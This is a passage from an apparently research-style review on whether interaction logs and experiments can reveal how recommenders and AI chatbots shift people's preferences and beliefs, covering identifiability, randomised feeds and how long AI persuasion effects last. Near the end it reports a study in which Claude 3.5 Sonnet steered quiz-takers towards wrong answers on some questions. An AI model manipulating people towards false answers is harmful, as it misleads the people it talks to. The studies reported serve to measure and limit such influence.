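| No penalty | Learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Penalised | Learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

In both pairs, the model correctly scored the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. It reversed the order of the two penalised recommenders, whose true scores were close. The gap between the first two recommenders shrank from 9.72 to 5.96 because the model overestimated the score of the recommender that shifted people most and underestimated the score of the one that shifted them least.

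A correct ranking is enough for choosing between two finished recommenders on the combined score, but not for setting the weight of a penalty. Suppose a designer knows the true engagement of the first two recommenders, 7.49 and 5.28, and penalises only the distance from the random feed. With the true distances, the penalised recommender scores higher if the weight λ is above 0.28. With the estimated distances, λ must be above 1.11, so a designer who relied on them and chose a weight of 0.5 would deploy the wrong recommender.

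The learned model accurately predicted how users would respond to the unpenalised recommender trained inside it, but not how they would have developed without that recommender. It estimated engagement at 6.49, when the actual figure was 6.40, and was fairly close on the value to users' initial selves. Nearly all of the error was in the value to their selves under a random feed, which the model estimated at 1.48 when the actual figure was −1.83.

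Carroll and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested the networks separately. They suggest this happens because the estimate of a user's starting point is only approximate and the baseline policy differs from those in the log. Yet their log was unusually favourable, because in half of the trajectories the recommender showed the same even mix as the random baseline 80% of the time. Most commercial logs come from recommenders optimised to personalise, so a model trained on them would have far less relevant data for estimating this baseline.

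The penalised recommender trained inside the model did slightly better with the simulated users than the model predicted, so there is no sign that it succeeded by exploiting the model's mistakes. It had little opportunity to do so, because each recommender could choose from only six kinds of slate.

Carroll and colleagues also tested a wrong choice model by giving the networks incorrect values for how consistently users with different tastes choose. The estimates of preferences stayed close to the best possible. With larger errors, the estimates got worse, but so did the predictions of users' choices. A designer can therefore compare choice models by how well they predict the choices in a real log, and pick the best.

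However, the test was mild, because the choice model had the right form and only its consistency settings were wrong. Real people also click on things because they are at the top of the screen, because a friend is in the picture or because they are too tired to look further. The researchers also did not report how the penalised recommenders perform when the choice model is wrong. They think assuming a known choice model is almost unavoidable, since learning it together with the hidden preferences and how those preferences change seems too hard. The alternative is to predict and penalise changes in behaviour instead of changes in preferences.

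The method recovers only the preferences that drive a person's next choice. If the bebop listener puts on ballads every evening in a stressful month, the model records a change of taste, although she may still think of herself as a jazz lover and expect to return to jazz. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of preference doesn't capture long-term preferences. They also expect real people to change in more complicated ways than their simulated users, for instance through their beliefs about the world, and think that learning these changes could take much more, and more varied, data.

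### What researchers have since done with real data

As of late 2026, no one seems to have applied the full method to real users and checked the estimated preferences. Researchers have tested parts of the problem, mostly by predicting behaviour.

The most similar model at commercial scale comes from Netflix. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a choice model to data on two million American users and about 7,000 titles. Like the 2022 method, it turns a person's viewing history into a current preference state and links that state to choices. Unlike the simulated users, the people in this model can choose to watch nothing. The model also adds a bonus to any title that Netflix recommends, to separate the effect of liking a title from the effect of being shown it.

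The researchers checked the model against an experiment that randomly changed how often different categories were recommended. The model predicted fairly well how viewers switched between titles, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and measured substitution. It also predicts that random recommendations would cut engagement by 16%. The experimental check is much better evidence than a simulation can give, although five of the six authors worked for Netflix. But the experiment tested how viewing shifts when recommendations change, not whether tastes change. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in tracking how preferences evolve than in establishing whether past choices cause later ones. If someone watches three horror films and the model then predicts a fourth, the films may have given her a taste for horror or only revealed one she already had.

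A penalty depends on predicting the difference between two policies. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions directly, using data from a randomised trial of two ranking policies on a large Asian shopping platform. They ran the same two policies on several simulated shoppers, all built on language models, and divided the simulated effect on clicks by the real one, so a perfect simulator would score 1.

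| Simulated shopper | Simulated effect ÷ real effect |
|---|---|
| Small language model, no training on shoppers | 0.004 |
| Customer-R1, trained on shopping records | 0.191 |
| Zhao and colleagues' own, trained on shopping records | 0.713 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2.154 |

In a separate test, Customer-R1 and the researchers' own simulator predicted a real shopper's next action with similar accuracy (31% and 32%). Yet Customer-R1 reproduced less than a fifth of the policy's effect, while the researchers' simulator reproduced 71%. Accuracy on the next choice, which the 2022 method trains for and its authors suggest checking, can therefore be a poor guide to how accurately a simulator estimates influence. The trial covered only one pair of policies, so the ratios might differ for another pair. And because it measured clicks, even a ratio of 1 would not show that a simulator models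 preferences correctly.

Other experiments on real people also measure only behaviour. *WatchLens* (2026) gave people either similar or varied suggestions after each video and swapped the two conditions after two days. People returned to the main feed more often with varied suggestions, but two days is a short time to look for a change in taste. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a long-horizon video recommender in commercial use whose designers reported a 0.85% rise in watch time from one change to its training. The survey points out that they never isolated how recommendations affect users later, so the gain isn't evidence that the recommender changed anyone's preferences. In *SimUSER* (2025), users simulated by a language model came to rate action and horror films more highly after seeing little else, but this doesn't show that real viewers would do the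 same.

A lasting change in behaviour can also have a cause outside the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., promoted clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. Late-night use among a randomly chosen group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and usage stayed higher for weeks after the clips stopped.

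Luo and colleagues argue that many people already had a taste for celebrity videos before the campaign, but the recommender had shown them too few such videos to detect it. The recommender learned from the new data the campaign produced and kept serving related content afterwards. Changes in what the platform showed after the campaign support this account, although the experiment randomised only the campaign and not the recommender's later learning. An analyst who had only viewing times could mistake the lasting rise for a lasting change in taste. The 2022 method has some protection against this mistake because its network takes in the slates the recommender offered as well as what people watched.

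## What interaction logs can and cannot reveal about influence

Luo and colleagues could trace the lasting rise in late-night viewing to the recommender because their records covered both what the platform showed and what people watched. But sometimes two explanations predict exactly the same log, and then no amount of data can separate them.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) gives a formal definition. Each process M that might have produced the data implies a single probability distribution, P(M), over the things an observer can record. A quantity θ is identifiable if P(M) ≠ P(M′) whenever θ(M) ≠ θ(M′). Influence is therefore identifiable from clicks only if any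 two processes with different amounts of influence produce different distributions of clicks.

### Two populations with identical clicks

Suppose a music service offers its users the same bebop track every day and logs whether they play or skip it. In one population, each user has a fixed probability p of playing it, and the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the other, every user starts with a probability of one half, and each response makes the same response more likely the next day. We can model each of these users as drawing from a Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Every day the user draws a ball at random, plays the track if it is red or skips it if it is black, then puts the ball back with another of the same colour.

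| First two days | Fixed tastes | Self-reinforcing tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Play, play | average of p² = 1/3 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| Play, skip | average of p(1 − p) = 1/6 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| Skip, play | average of (1 − p)p = 1/6 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| Skip, skip | average of (1 − p)² = 1/3 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |

In both populations, someone who plays the track on the first day plays it again on the second with probability 2/3. With fixed tastes, this happens because most people who play it on the first day already liked it, whereas with self-reinforcing tastes, playing it made them like it more.

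The match holds for histories of any length. In the urn population, the probability of a particular sequence of n days with k plays is a product of fractions. The numerators run from 1 to k for the plays and from 1 to n − k for the skips, and the denominators run from 2 to n + 1. The product is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, which is also the average of p^k(1 − p)^(n−k) over all values of p. A network that learns from these logs, as in the 2022 method of Carroll and colleagues, could therefore predict the next play as accurately as possible without indicating which population produced the logs.

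Yet the service shifts only the users in the second population. If it had never offered the track, they would all have stayed at one half. Because it did, each of them drifts towards a long-run rate that could be anywhere from 0 to 1 and is on average 0.25 away from one half.

The service could tell the two populations apart by playing the track automatically for everyone on the first day. If a forced play affects people as a chosen one does, the share who play the track on the second day stays at 1/2 in the first population and rises to 2/3 in the second. After ten forced plays, the shares would be 1/2 and 11/12.

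Other experiments would fail to distinguish the two populations. Suppose the service withholds the track from a random half of its users for a month and then offers it to everybody. In the second population, the users who had it all month have drifted up or down, but the drifts balance exactly, so the group's later plays follow the same distribution as those of users just starting. The trial would find no difference between the two halves in either population, although in the second the track changed nearly everyone who had it. An experiment has to change whatever causes the influence, which here is the response rather than the offer.

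### Selection that looks like influence

Economists encountered this problem in employment records. People who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year, and *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two explanations. In true state dependence, being unemployed changes people's preferences, prices or constraints, so an otherwise identical person who had kept their job would now behave differently. In spurious state dependence, people differ in some lasting way that nobody measured, and past unemployment only indicates which kind of person someone is. A short-term programme that creates jobs has lasting benefits under true state dependence, but under spurious state dependence the benefits end with the programme.

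In Heckman's urn example of state dependence, drawing a red ball represents experiencing the event and adds red balls to the urn, while drawing a black one adds nothing. If each person's urn starts with one ball of each color and each red draw adds one red ball, the share of people who experience the event rises from 1/2 in the first period to 7/12 in the second. Fixed differences between people can't produce this rise, so the log can reveal the influence here, provided that nothing else pushed the share up. Another of Heckman's checks follows one person for long enough to see whether their probability changes. That check would miss the influence in the Pólya urn, because each user's history looks like draws at a constant rate.

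Heckman applied a more general model to married women's employment and found that past work was an important influence on present work among women beyond their childbearing years, but seemed to have only a weak effect among younger women. Methods that did not properly control for differences between women greatly overstated the effect. Analysts of platform logs should probably expect to overstate the effect of past listening too, because the heaviest listeners to any kind of music include many who liked it to begin with.

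With stronger assumptions, researchers can sometimes distinguish differences between users from the effects of experience. Long enough histories can make this possible if users fall into a few types and some recorded circumstance affects each type's choices differently. This doesn't work in the urn example, which has an unlimited number of types and no such circumstance.

Shalizi and Thomas ask why Ian might jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Joey may have inspired him, which they call contagion. Or the two may be thrill-seekers who became friends through a shared love of roller coasters, an example of homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Joey's jump predicts Ian's either way, but restraining Joey would help keep Ian on the bridge only if there is contagion. Shalizi and Thomas prove that analysts can't identify contagion from observational data if unrecorded traits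 affect both friendship and behaviour. Controlling for each person's past behaviour doesn't help, and neither does assuming linear relationships. Analysts would have to record either the traits that drive friendship or the traits that drive behaviour. One study they discuss matched users of an instant-messaging service on 46 characteristics, but its estimate of contagion could still include the effect of an unrecorded trait.

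Researchers can mistake selection for influence even in laboratory experiments. In a free-choice experiment, participants rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. According to the review *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, researchers have found this repeatedly for six decades and have traditionally attributed it to cognitive dissonance or to people inferring what they like from what they chose.

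Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, dispute that interpretation. Ratings are noisy, and a choice gives extra information about what the person already preferred. Suppose a person's true liking for any poster is either 4 or 6, with equal probability, and each rating is randomly one point too high or one point too low. If she rates two posters 5, each is equally likely to be a 4 or a 6. If she then picks the one she truly prefers, or picks at random when she likes them equally, the chosen poster has an average true value of 5.5 and the rejected one 4.5. Her second ratings will therefore differ by one point on average, even though her preferences never changed.

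Chen and Risen tested this by having some participants give both sets of ratings before they chose. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* reports that these participants' ratings still spread apart, even though the choice came too late to have caused it. The amount of spread did not differ from that in the usual procedure. This is strong evidence against the standard design, but it doesn't establish that choosing never changes preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, argue that the mathematical proof behind the criticism is incorrect as it stands. They also point out that ratings spread apart in experiments with blind choices, which should not have this flaw.

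### What people want and how they choose

An analyst who could predict every choice the bebop listener would make in any situation still could not tell from those choices alone what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action, and a planner p, which turns reward functions into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Observers see only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour.

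Three accounts fit a woman who plays bebop every evening:

- She wants to hear bebop and picks what she wants most.
- She wants to avoid bebop and always picks what she wants least.
- She wants nothing in particular and plays bebop by reflex.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, picks the wrong ones. The second account takes hardly more code than the first, because it only reverses the signs of both the reward function and the planner. A realistic account, with a person's actual wants and a long list of specific biases, takes more code than any of the three. The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which observations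 of behaviour alone can't supply.

Inference may still be possible despite this result. People often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, which suggests that they share many such assumptions, and a designer could build these in. But the result does limit Carroll and colleagues' advice to compare choice models by how well they predict a real log. That comparison can eliminate a model that predicts badly, but it can't distinguish between two models that predict the same choices from different preferences.

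A penalty on preference shifts can be applied wrongly whenever behaviour changes. A listener who plays more bebop may have come to like it more, or may only be following the same taste more consistently. An analyst who holds the consistency setting β fixed will count both as a change in preference, and would therefore penalise a music assistant that merely helped the listener find what she already liked.

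### Exposures, outside events and new policies

A recommender creates its own version of homophily because it matches people with content they are likely to want. Suppose half of a service's users are about to get into jazz and will play eight bebop tracks next month, while the other half will play two. Recommendations have no effect on either group, but the service promotes bebop to 80% of the first and 20% of the second. The people who saw the promotion then play 6.8 tracks on average and the others play 3.2, so in a simple comparison the promotion appears to add 3.6 tracks, even though it had no effect. If the recommender predicted people's tastes perfectly, the apparent effect would grow to 6. Everyone in the first group and no one in the second would see the promotion, so it would be impossible to compare people within the same group who did and didn't see it.

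Unlike most outside researchers, the platform can record all the information the recommender used and the probability of each recommendation. Analysts can then correct for the recommender's selection of its audience by weighting each case by one divided by that probability. However, Xu, Tan and colleagues warn in *Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2021) that this method depends on accurate probabilities and tends to give highly variable estimates. Someone who saw an item that had a 1% chance of appearing counts a hundred times as much as someone who was certain to see it. The weights also don't correct for things users look up for themselves. For example, mood may affect both which song a person plays and how they rate it.

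Events outside the platform change people too, and often change what they see at the same time. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a heatwave makes almost everyone want ice cream. Comparing people who did and didn't see an advert during the same heatwave removes this common effect, but not effects that differ between people, as when rain increases some users' interest in game consoles more than others'. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes a related problem among friends, who tend to share surroundings as well as tastes.

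Ordinary drift can look like fading influence. In another of Heckman's urns, some of the balls are replaced at random after every draw, whatever colour was drawn. Past choices then predict choices in the near future better than those in the distant future, although they have no effect on either. If a listener's enthusiasm for bebop fades after a promotion ends, the promotion's effect may be wearing off, or her tastes may be drifting as they would have anyway.

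A new policy may also put people in situations that no log contains. Suppose no user of the music service has heard the same track more than five times in a week. Mere exposure, and a rule in which people tire of a track from the sixth play onwards, could fit this log equally well but make opposite predictions about a policy that plays the track twenty times. Even varied logs contain few long sequences that match a new policy. If the old recommender had a one-in-ten chance of making the same choice as the new policy at each step, only about one sequence in ten billion would match it for ten steps. The problem is worse for chatbots, since a new chatbot can write messages that no earlier one wrote. Analysts have to fill these gaps with a model's predictions, which they can't check against the log.

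### Papers that claim identifiability

Some papers nevertheless prove that a platform can recover users' preferences from their behavior. Such a proof is useful only if its assumptions are plausible for real people.

In the model of biased assimilation, every recommendation changes the user's taste, but Dean and Morgenstern show that ratings can still reveal the user's initial taste. The recommended items must span the space of tastes, so if tastes have three dimensions, the platform must recommend at least three items that point in independent directions. The result is local, so it rules out other initial tastes close to the true one but not necessarily distant ones.

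The proof depends mainly on the analyst knowing exactly how people change, including how strongly they respond at each step. Suppose a user's records begin only after ten showings of an item, when her affinity for it is 0.83. Her affinity started at 0.50 if her responsiveness η is 0.1, but at 0.68 if η is 0.05. Dean and Morgenstern leave open how to estimate the rule of change when people's tastes also develop for internal reasons. Their result therefore can't show whether recommendations influence people, because the proof assumes that this influence exists and that the analyst knows its strength.

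*Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) goes further and claims to recover hidden preferences as they change. It uses changes in each user's social network as a source of outside variation. If a preference consists of n hidden numbers, the user's behaviour can reveal them when the network affects preferences in enough different ways. The paper's theorem requires 2n + 1 sufficiently different states of the network, or 129 if n is 64. The numbers must also vary independently of one another, given the user's previous preferences and the network.

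The least plausible assumption in the causal model of Li and colleagues is that users' tastes do not affect how the network develops. People often form ties because they share tastes, a tendency called homophily.

Even if the assumptions held, the guarantee would be too weak for a penalty, because it fixes each hidden number only up to an unknown one-to-one transformation. If that transformation were squaring, a shift from 0.2 to 0.4 would appear as 0.12, and an equal shift from 0.6 to 0.8 as 0.28. The paper's basic equation for how preferences change also includes the network and past preferences but not the recommended item, although some later formulas do include the item. Li and colleagues measured how well their system recommended items to simulated users, so the results don't show that it recovered anyone's preferences.

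Xu and colleagues use a technique called front-door adjustment. It can estimate an effect despite hidden causes if the whole effect passes through something observable. Here the observable link is an item's fixed features, m, such as its colour, brand and description. The formula for how user u would respond, y, if the system recommended item v is:

P(y | u, do(v)) = Σ_m P(m | v) · Σ_v′ P(v′ | u) · P(y | u, v′, m)

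The term do(v) means the system intervenes to recommend the item, instead of observing that the user encountered it. The inner sum averages over the other items, v′, that the user might have encountered.

The method assumes that an item affects the user only through its listed features. This assumption could fail if people want a product for its reputation, which no description includes. Xu and colleagues accept that some of the effect may bypass the features, but argue that this part will be small if analysts choose the features well. More fundamentally, the last term requires the user's response to one item with the features of another. No log contains this response, because each item comes with its own features. Xu and colleagues concede that this makes their target unidentifiable, and use responses to similar items instead.

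That may be a sensible way to recommend laptops, and their system outperformed the alternatives they tested, but better recommendations are not evidence that a method has isolated a causal effect. The effect is also the wrong one to base a penalty on, because it concerns how a user would respond to an item now, not how the item would change her later preferences.

### What randomised feeds add

Random assignment removes several of these problems at once. If chance decides which feed people get, the groups start with the same tastes, friends and circumstances on average, and the same events happen to both. Any later difference must come from the feed or from luck, and a large enough sample makes luck an unlikely explanation. For example, in an experiment in India, Kalra could attribute changes in viewing to the random feed even though no one had measured all the ways users differed.

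*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu et al., 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. The researchers built a site that resembled YouTube and showed real YouTube videos. They altered YouTube's recommendations to be either politically balanced or slanted to one side, and participants chose what to watch. Slanted viewing in an ordinary log could come from the recommender or the viewer, but in these experiments the researchers controlled the recommendations. Across more than 130,000 altered recommendations, they found only limited effects on policy attitudes. However, the exposure was brief, and they acknowledge that academic experiments may be unable to detect effects of a realistic size.

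In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues describe a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They reordered each participant's feed as it loaded, without the platform's help, using a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. People who saw fewer of these posts came to feel warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more came to feel colder. Each effect was a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale.

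The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues varied the political slant of videos and measured opinions on policy, while Piccardi and colleagues varied the hostility of posts and measured feelings about opponents. A designer who penalised only shifts in policy opinions could therefore miss the influence found in the experiment on X. That effect is also small enough that a less precise survey might have missed it, and Kalra's failure to detect a change in political attitudes does not rule out a small one.

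Randomisation leaves three problems unsolved. The 2-point difference on X is an average, which can hide much larger shifts in a few people. The participants reported their own feelings, and inferring what people want from survey answers has the same problem as inferring it from what they do. Effects can also spread between the groups. If a person with a calmer feed writes friendlier posts, people in the other group may read them, and the measured difference will then be smaller than the full effect.

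Each experiment also compares only particular feeds. The one on X estimates what happens when a feed contains more or less hostility than usual, but it doesn't show how those users would have felt without X or how they would respond to a recommender that nobody has built. Designers still need a user dynamics model for those questions, but they can use experiments to check whether it predicts the measured differences between feeds, as Zhao and colleagues did with clicks.

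What a platform can learn depends on what it randomises. If it replaces one recommendation in a hundred with a random item, it can measure how people respond to a single unexpected item with little loss of engagement. It can use these responses to calculate the effect of a month of such items only if the effects add up, which they don't under most of the hand-built rules. Under the mere-exposure rule with a rate of 0.1, the first play of bebop moves a listener's taste from 0 to 0.1, and thirty plays move it to 0.96. Adding up thirty equal effects would give 3. To measure a month's accumulated shift without relying on such a rule, a platform has to keep the same people on the same feed for a month.

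## How long belief changes from AI conversations last and how much people differ

Researchers who study chatbots have mostly assigned people at random to a single conversation, which is cheaper than keeping them on one feed for a month. They measure a belief before and after the conversation, then contact the same people again weeks or months later. They usually measure the shift relative to a comparison group that chats with an AI about something unrelated.

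### Experiments that went back to the same people

Much of this work builds on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds with evidence tailored to that person, while a control group discussed something else. Belief fell by about 20% on average, which would take someone at 80 down to 64, and the effect was still present two months later. Participants also came to believe less in conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed, so a penalty that measured only beliefs about the topic of conversation would miss part of the shift.

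The published figures needed correcting. *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, by Phelan for the publisher of *Science*, reports that participants were not screened in the analysis as the article described, and that a coding error had added spliced rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. They report that the results keep the same direction, significance and approximate size. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students have reproduced the findings in two experiments. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, also reports a reduction for those theories. The immediate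 effect looks well supported. The evidence that it lasts two months is weaker, because only the smaller of the two original studies included a follow-up.

Changes in political attitudes seem to fade faster. In the experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with a language model that argued for a set position on a political issue. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

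Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied the 2024 US presidential election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, over 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then spent about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for one of them. People who already supported that candidate barely changed their ratings, while opponents shifted by about 4 points out of 100 with one chatbot and 2.3 with the other. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, write that roughly a third of the shift remained after a month, which would leave a little over 1 point of a 4-point shift.

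*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader who argued for it, without being told which. The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, elite competitive debaters and professional fundraisers. In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's remaining effect is 0.4 to 3.3, so some effect probably survived. The interval for the human persuaders includes zero.

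The team ran a separate experiment on behaviour, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

| Experiment | Typical conversation | Delay | What remained |
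|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy beliefs | 3 rounds | 2 months | Effect still present |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 9 minutes | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, support for candidates | 6 minutes | 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy attitudes | 14 minutes | 10 months (median) | About 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | 10 minutes | 4.5 months | Nothing detectable |

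The size of the lasting effect also depends on the baseline. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI in the 2026 study shifted people by 12.9 points at first and 1.9 later. If a campaign would otherwise have paid human persuaders to hold the same conversations, the shift the AI caused was 5.6 points at first and 1.5 later.

Drop-out makes all these figures less certain. The 2,782 people who answered the policy questions again were about 69% of the roughly 4,050 participants. If the conversations had no lasting effect on the missing 31%, the overall average would be 1.3 points instead of 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues report that people returned at the same rate whether they had talked to an AI or a human, and that the AI's lead over humans remained after several corrections for drop-out. However, they did not preregister the follow-up, which leaves more room for choices made after seeing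 the data.

### Two measurements don't fix a curve

A designer who wants to penalise lasting influence has to know what happens between and after the measurements. Suppose a conversation shifts people by 10 points and the shift stands at 6 a month later. A common way to describe the decline is:

E(t) = c + (E₀ − c)e^(−kt)

Here E₀ is the immediate effect, t is the time since the conversation, c is the level at which the effect settles and k is the speed of decline. The experiment gives E₀ and one later value, which aren't enough to determine both c and k. If c is zero, k must be 0.51 a month and the effect shrinks by 40% every month. If c is 5, k must be 1.61 a month and most of the decline is over by the second measurement. Some forgetting instead follows a curve such as E₀/(1 + t)^0.74, where the percentage lost each month gets smaller over time. All three curves fit both measurements.

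| Assumed course | After 1 month | After 6 months | Shift added up over the first year (points × months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 40% every month | 6 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Slows down steadily | 6 | 2.4 | 37 |
| Settles at 5 | 6 | 5 | 63 |

The curves' forecasts for six months differ about tenfold, and a penalty that adds up the shift over a year differs about threefold. Over five years, the penalty would be 20 under the first curve and about 300 under the last. A larger sample would make the measurements of 10 and 6 more precise, but it would not help researchers choose between the curves. They would need a third measurement to choose one and a fourth to check that choice.

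The hand-built models of belief change don't establish how long a shift lasts, because weighted averaging predicts no fading, while the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts that a fixed share of the shift disappears each round.

Together, the political experiments give a rough test of how the effect fades. If 40% of an effect remains after a month and the same proportional loss continues, 12.9 points would shrink to 0.13 after five months and to almost zero after ten. The 2026 study found 1.9 points, and the lower end of its interval is 0.4. The steadily slowing curve, fitted to the same 40%, predicts about 0.5 points after ten months, which is just inside the interval. A curve that settles at 1.9 also fits, but only because it was chosen to match that result. So a constant rate of loss looks wrong, but these results don't show whether the effect keeps fading slowly or part of it is permanent.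 The comparison also assumes that both studies would have found the same share remaining after a month, although they used different models, issues and participants.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effects kept at least as large a share of their original size as the human persuaders' effects did. They had a reason to expect the AI's effects to fade faster. The AI wrote 294 words per reply on average and answered within a second, which may have left people little chance to think of counterarguments, and psychologists have found that attitudes formed with less thought tend to be less stable.

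An average can also fade without any individual's shift fading in the same way. In the example that settles at 5, everyone may keep half of the original shift, or half of the people may keep all 10 points permanently while the rest lose most of theirs within the month. The average is the same at every point in time in both cases, so a designer has to know how people differ to predict who will still hold the new belief a year later.

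### What a change score mixes together

Participants in these experiments usually end up with one rating from before the conversation and one from after it. For a single person, the change between them is:

change = drift + response + (second error − first error)

Drift is how the person's belief would have moved without the persuasive conversation. Response is the shift the conversation causes. Errors are chance influences on each rating, such as misreading a question or being in a bad mood. Such errors probably caused some of the inconsistent answers in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues.

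Suppose an argument moves every person by exactly 5 points, nobody's view changes for any other reason, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 7. The measured changes will average 5 points, but their standard deviation will be about 10, because each change includes the errors from two ratings. Roughly one person in 15 will seem to have shifted by 20 points or more, and almost a third will seem to have moved away from the argument. If the ratings were instead perfectly accurate and people's true responses varied around the same average with a standard deviation of 10, the measured changes would look the same. An analyst therefore can't tell from these changes alone whether the people with the largest ones are more susceptible to the argument or just had larger rating errors.

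Starting views also complicate comparisons between people. Someone who happens to give an unusually low first rating will tend to give a higher second one even if the conversation had no effect, so people who began furthest from the argument will seem to respond most. People near the top of the scale also have little room to move up. In a randomized experiment, researchers can correct for the chance low ratings by comparing treated and control participants with similar starting scores, since such ratings affect both groups similarly. This comparison doesn't correct for the lack of room. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose starting agreement was at the 25th percentile and 3.7 among those at the 75th, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that lack of room may explain part of the difference.

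The control group helps show how much people's responses to persuasion vary, because its changes contain drift and error but no such response. If the standard deviation of the changes is 10 in the control group and 14 in the treated group, the responses have a standard deviation of √(14² − 10²), or about 9.8, provided that they are unrelated to drift and error. No experiment with one conversation per person can check this condition. For example, if half of the participants would end at 40 without the conversation and half at 60, and the conversation swaps the two halves, everyone shifts by 20 points but the average and the spread are the same in both groups.

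Repeated measurements work better. Asking the same question several times before the conversation shows how large the measurement errors are and which way people are drifting. Giving each person many randomly assigned conversations shows whether some respond more than others. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with the persuaders, some of whom held dozens of conversations each. After allowing for chance, human persuaders of the same type differed very little in persuasiveness (pooled standard deviation of 0.7 points), and none clearly outperformed the AI.

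Each person the persuaders talked to had only about four conversations, on different issues and with a mix of AI, human and control partners. The statistical model accounts for each person's general tendency to give high or low ratings, but not for how responsive each person is to AI. We therefore know much more about how persuaders differ than about how the people they talk to differ.

### Similar groups, different individuals

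Researchers more often compare groups, which respond fairly similarly. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), whom Hackenburg and colleagues cite, analysed 59 randomised experiments on political advertising and found small effects regardless of context, message, sender or receiver. The 2026 study divided participants by 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which gave 49 subgroups. The AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them, by 3.3 to 9.0 points. Only starting attitude and prior knowledge of the issue clearly changed the size of this lead, and knowledge changed it by less than 2 points.

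Given these results, a designer who needs only the average effect should be able to apply an estimate from one sample to another with a different mix of ages or party loyalties. But similar subgroup averages are little evidence that individuals respond similarly. Suppose one person in ten shifts by 50 points and the others don't shift at all. If such people are equally common among men and women and on the left and right, every one of these groups shifts by 5 points on average. Comparing subgroups would reveal the susceptible minority only if researchers happened to divide people by the characteristic that makes them susceptible.

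The subgroup figures from 2026 also measure the difference between the effects of AI and human persuaders. That difference could be 6 points in two groups even if the AI's effect was 8 points and the human's 2 in one group, and 16 and 10 in the other.

Some studies suggest large individual differences. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. On average, people chose the answer it argued for on 67.5% of questions, but individual rates ranged from 10% to 100%.

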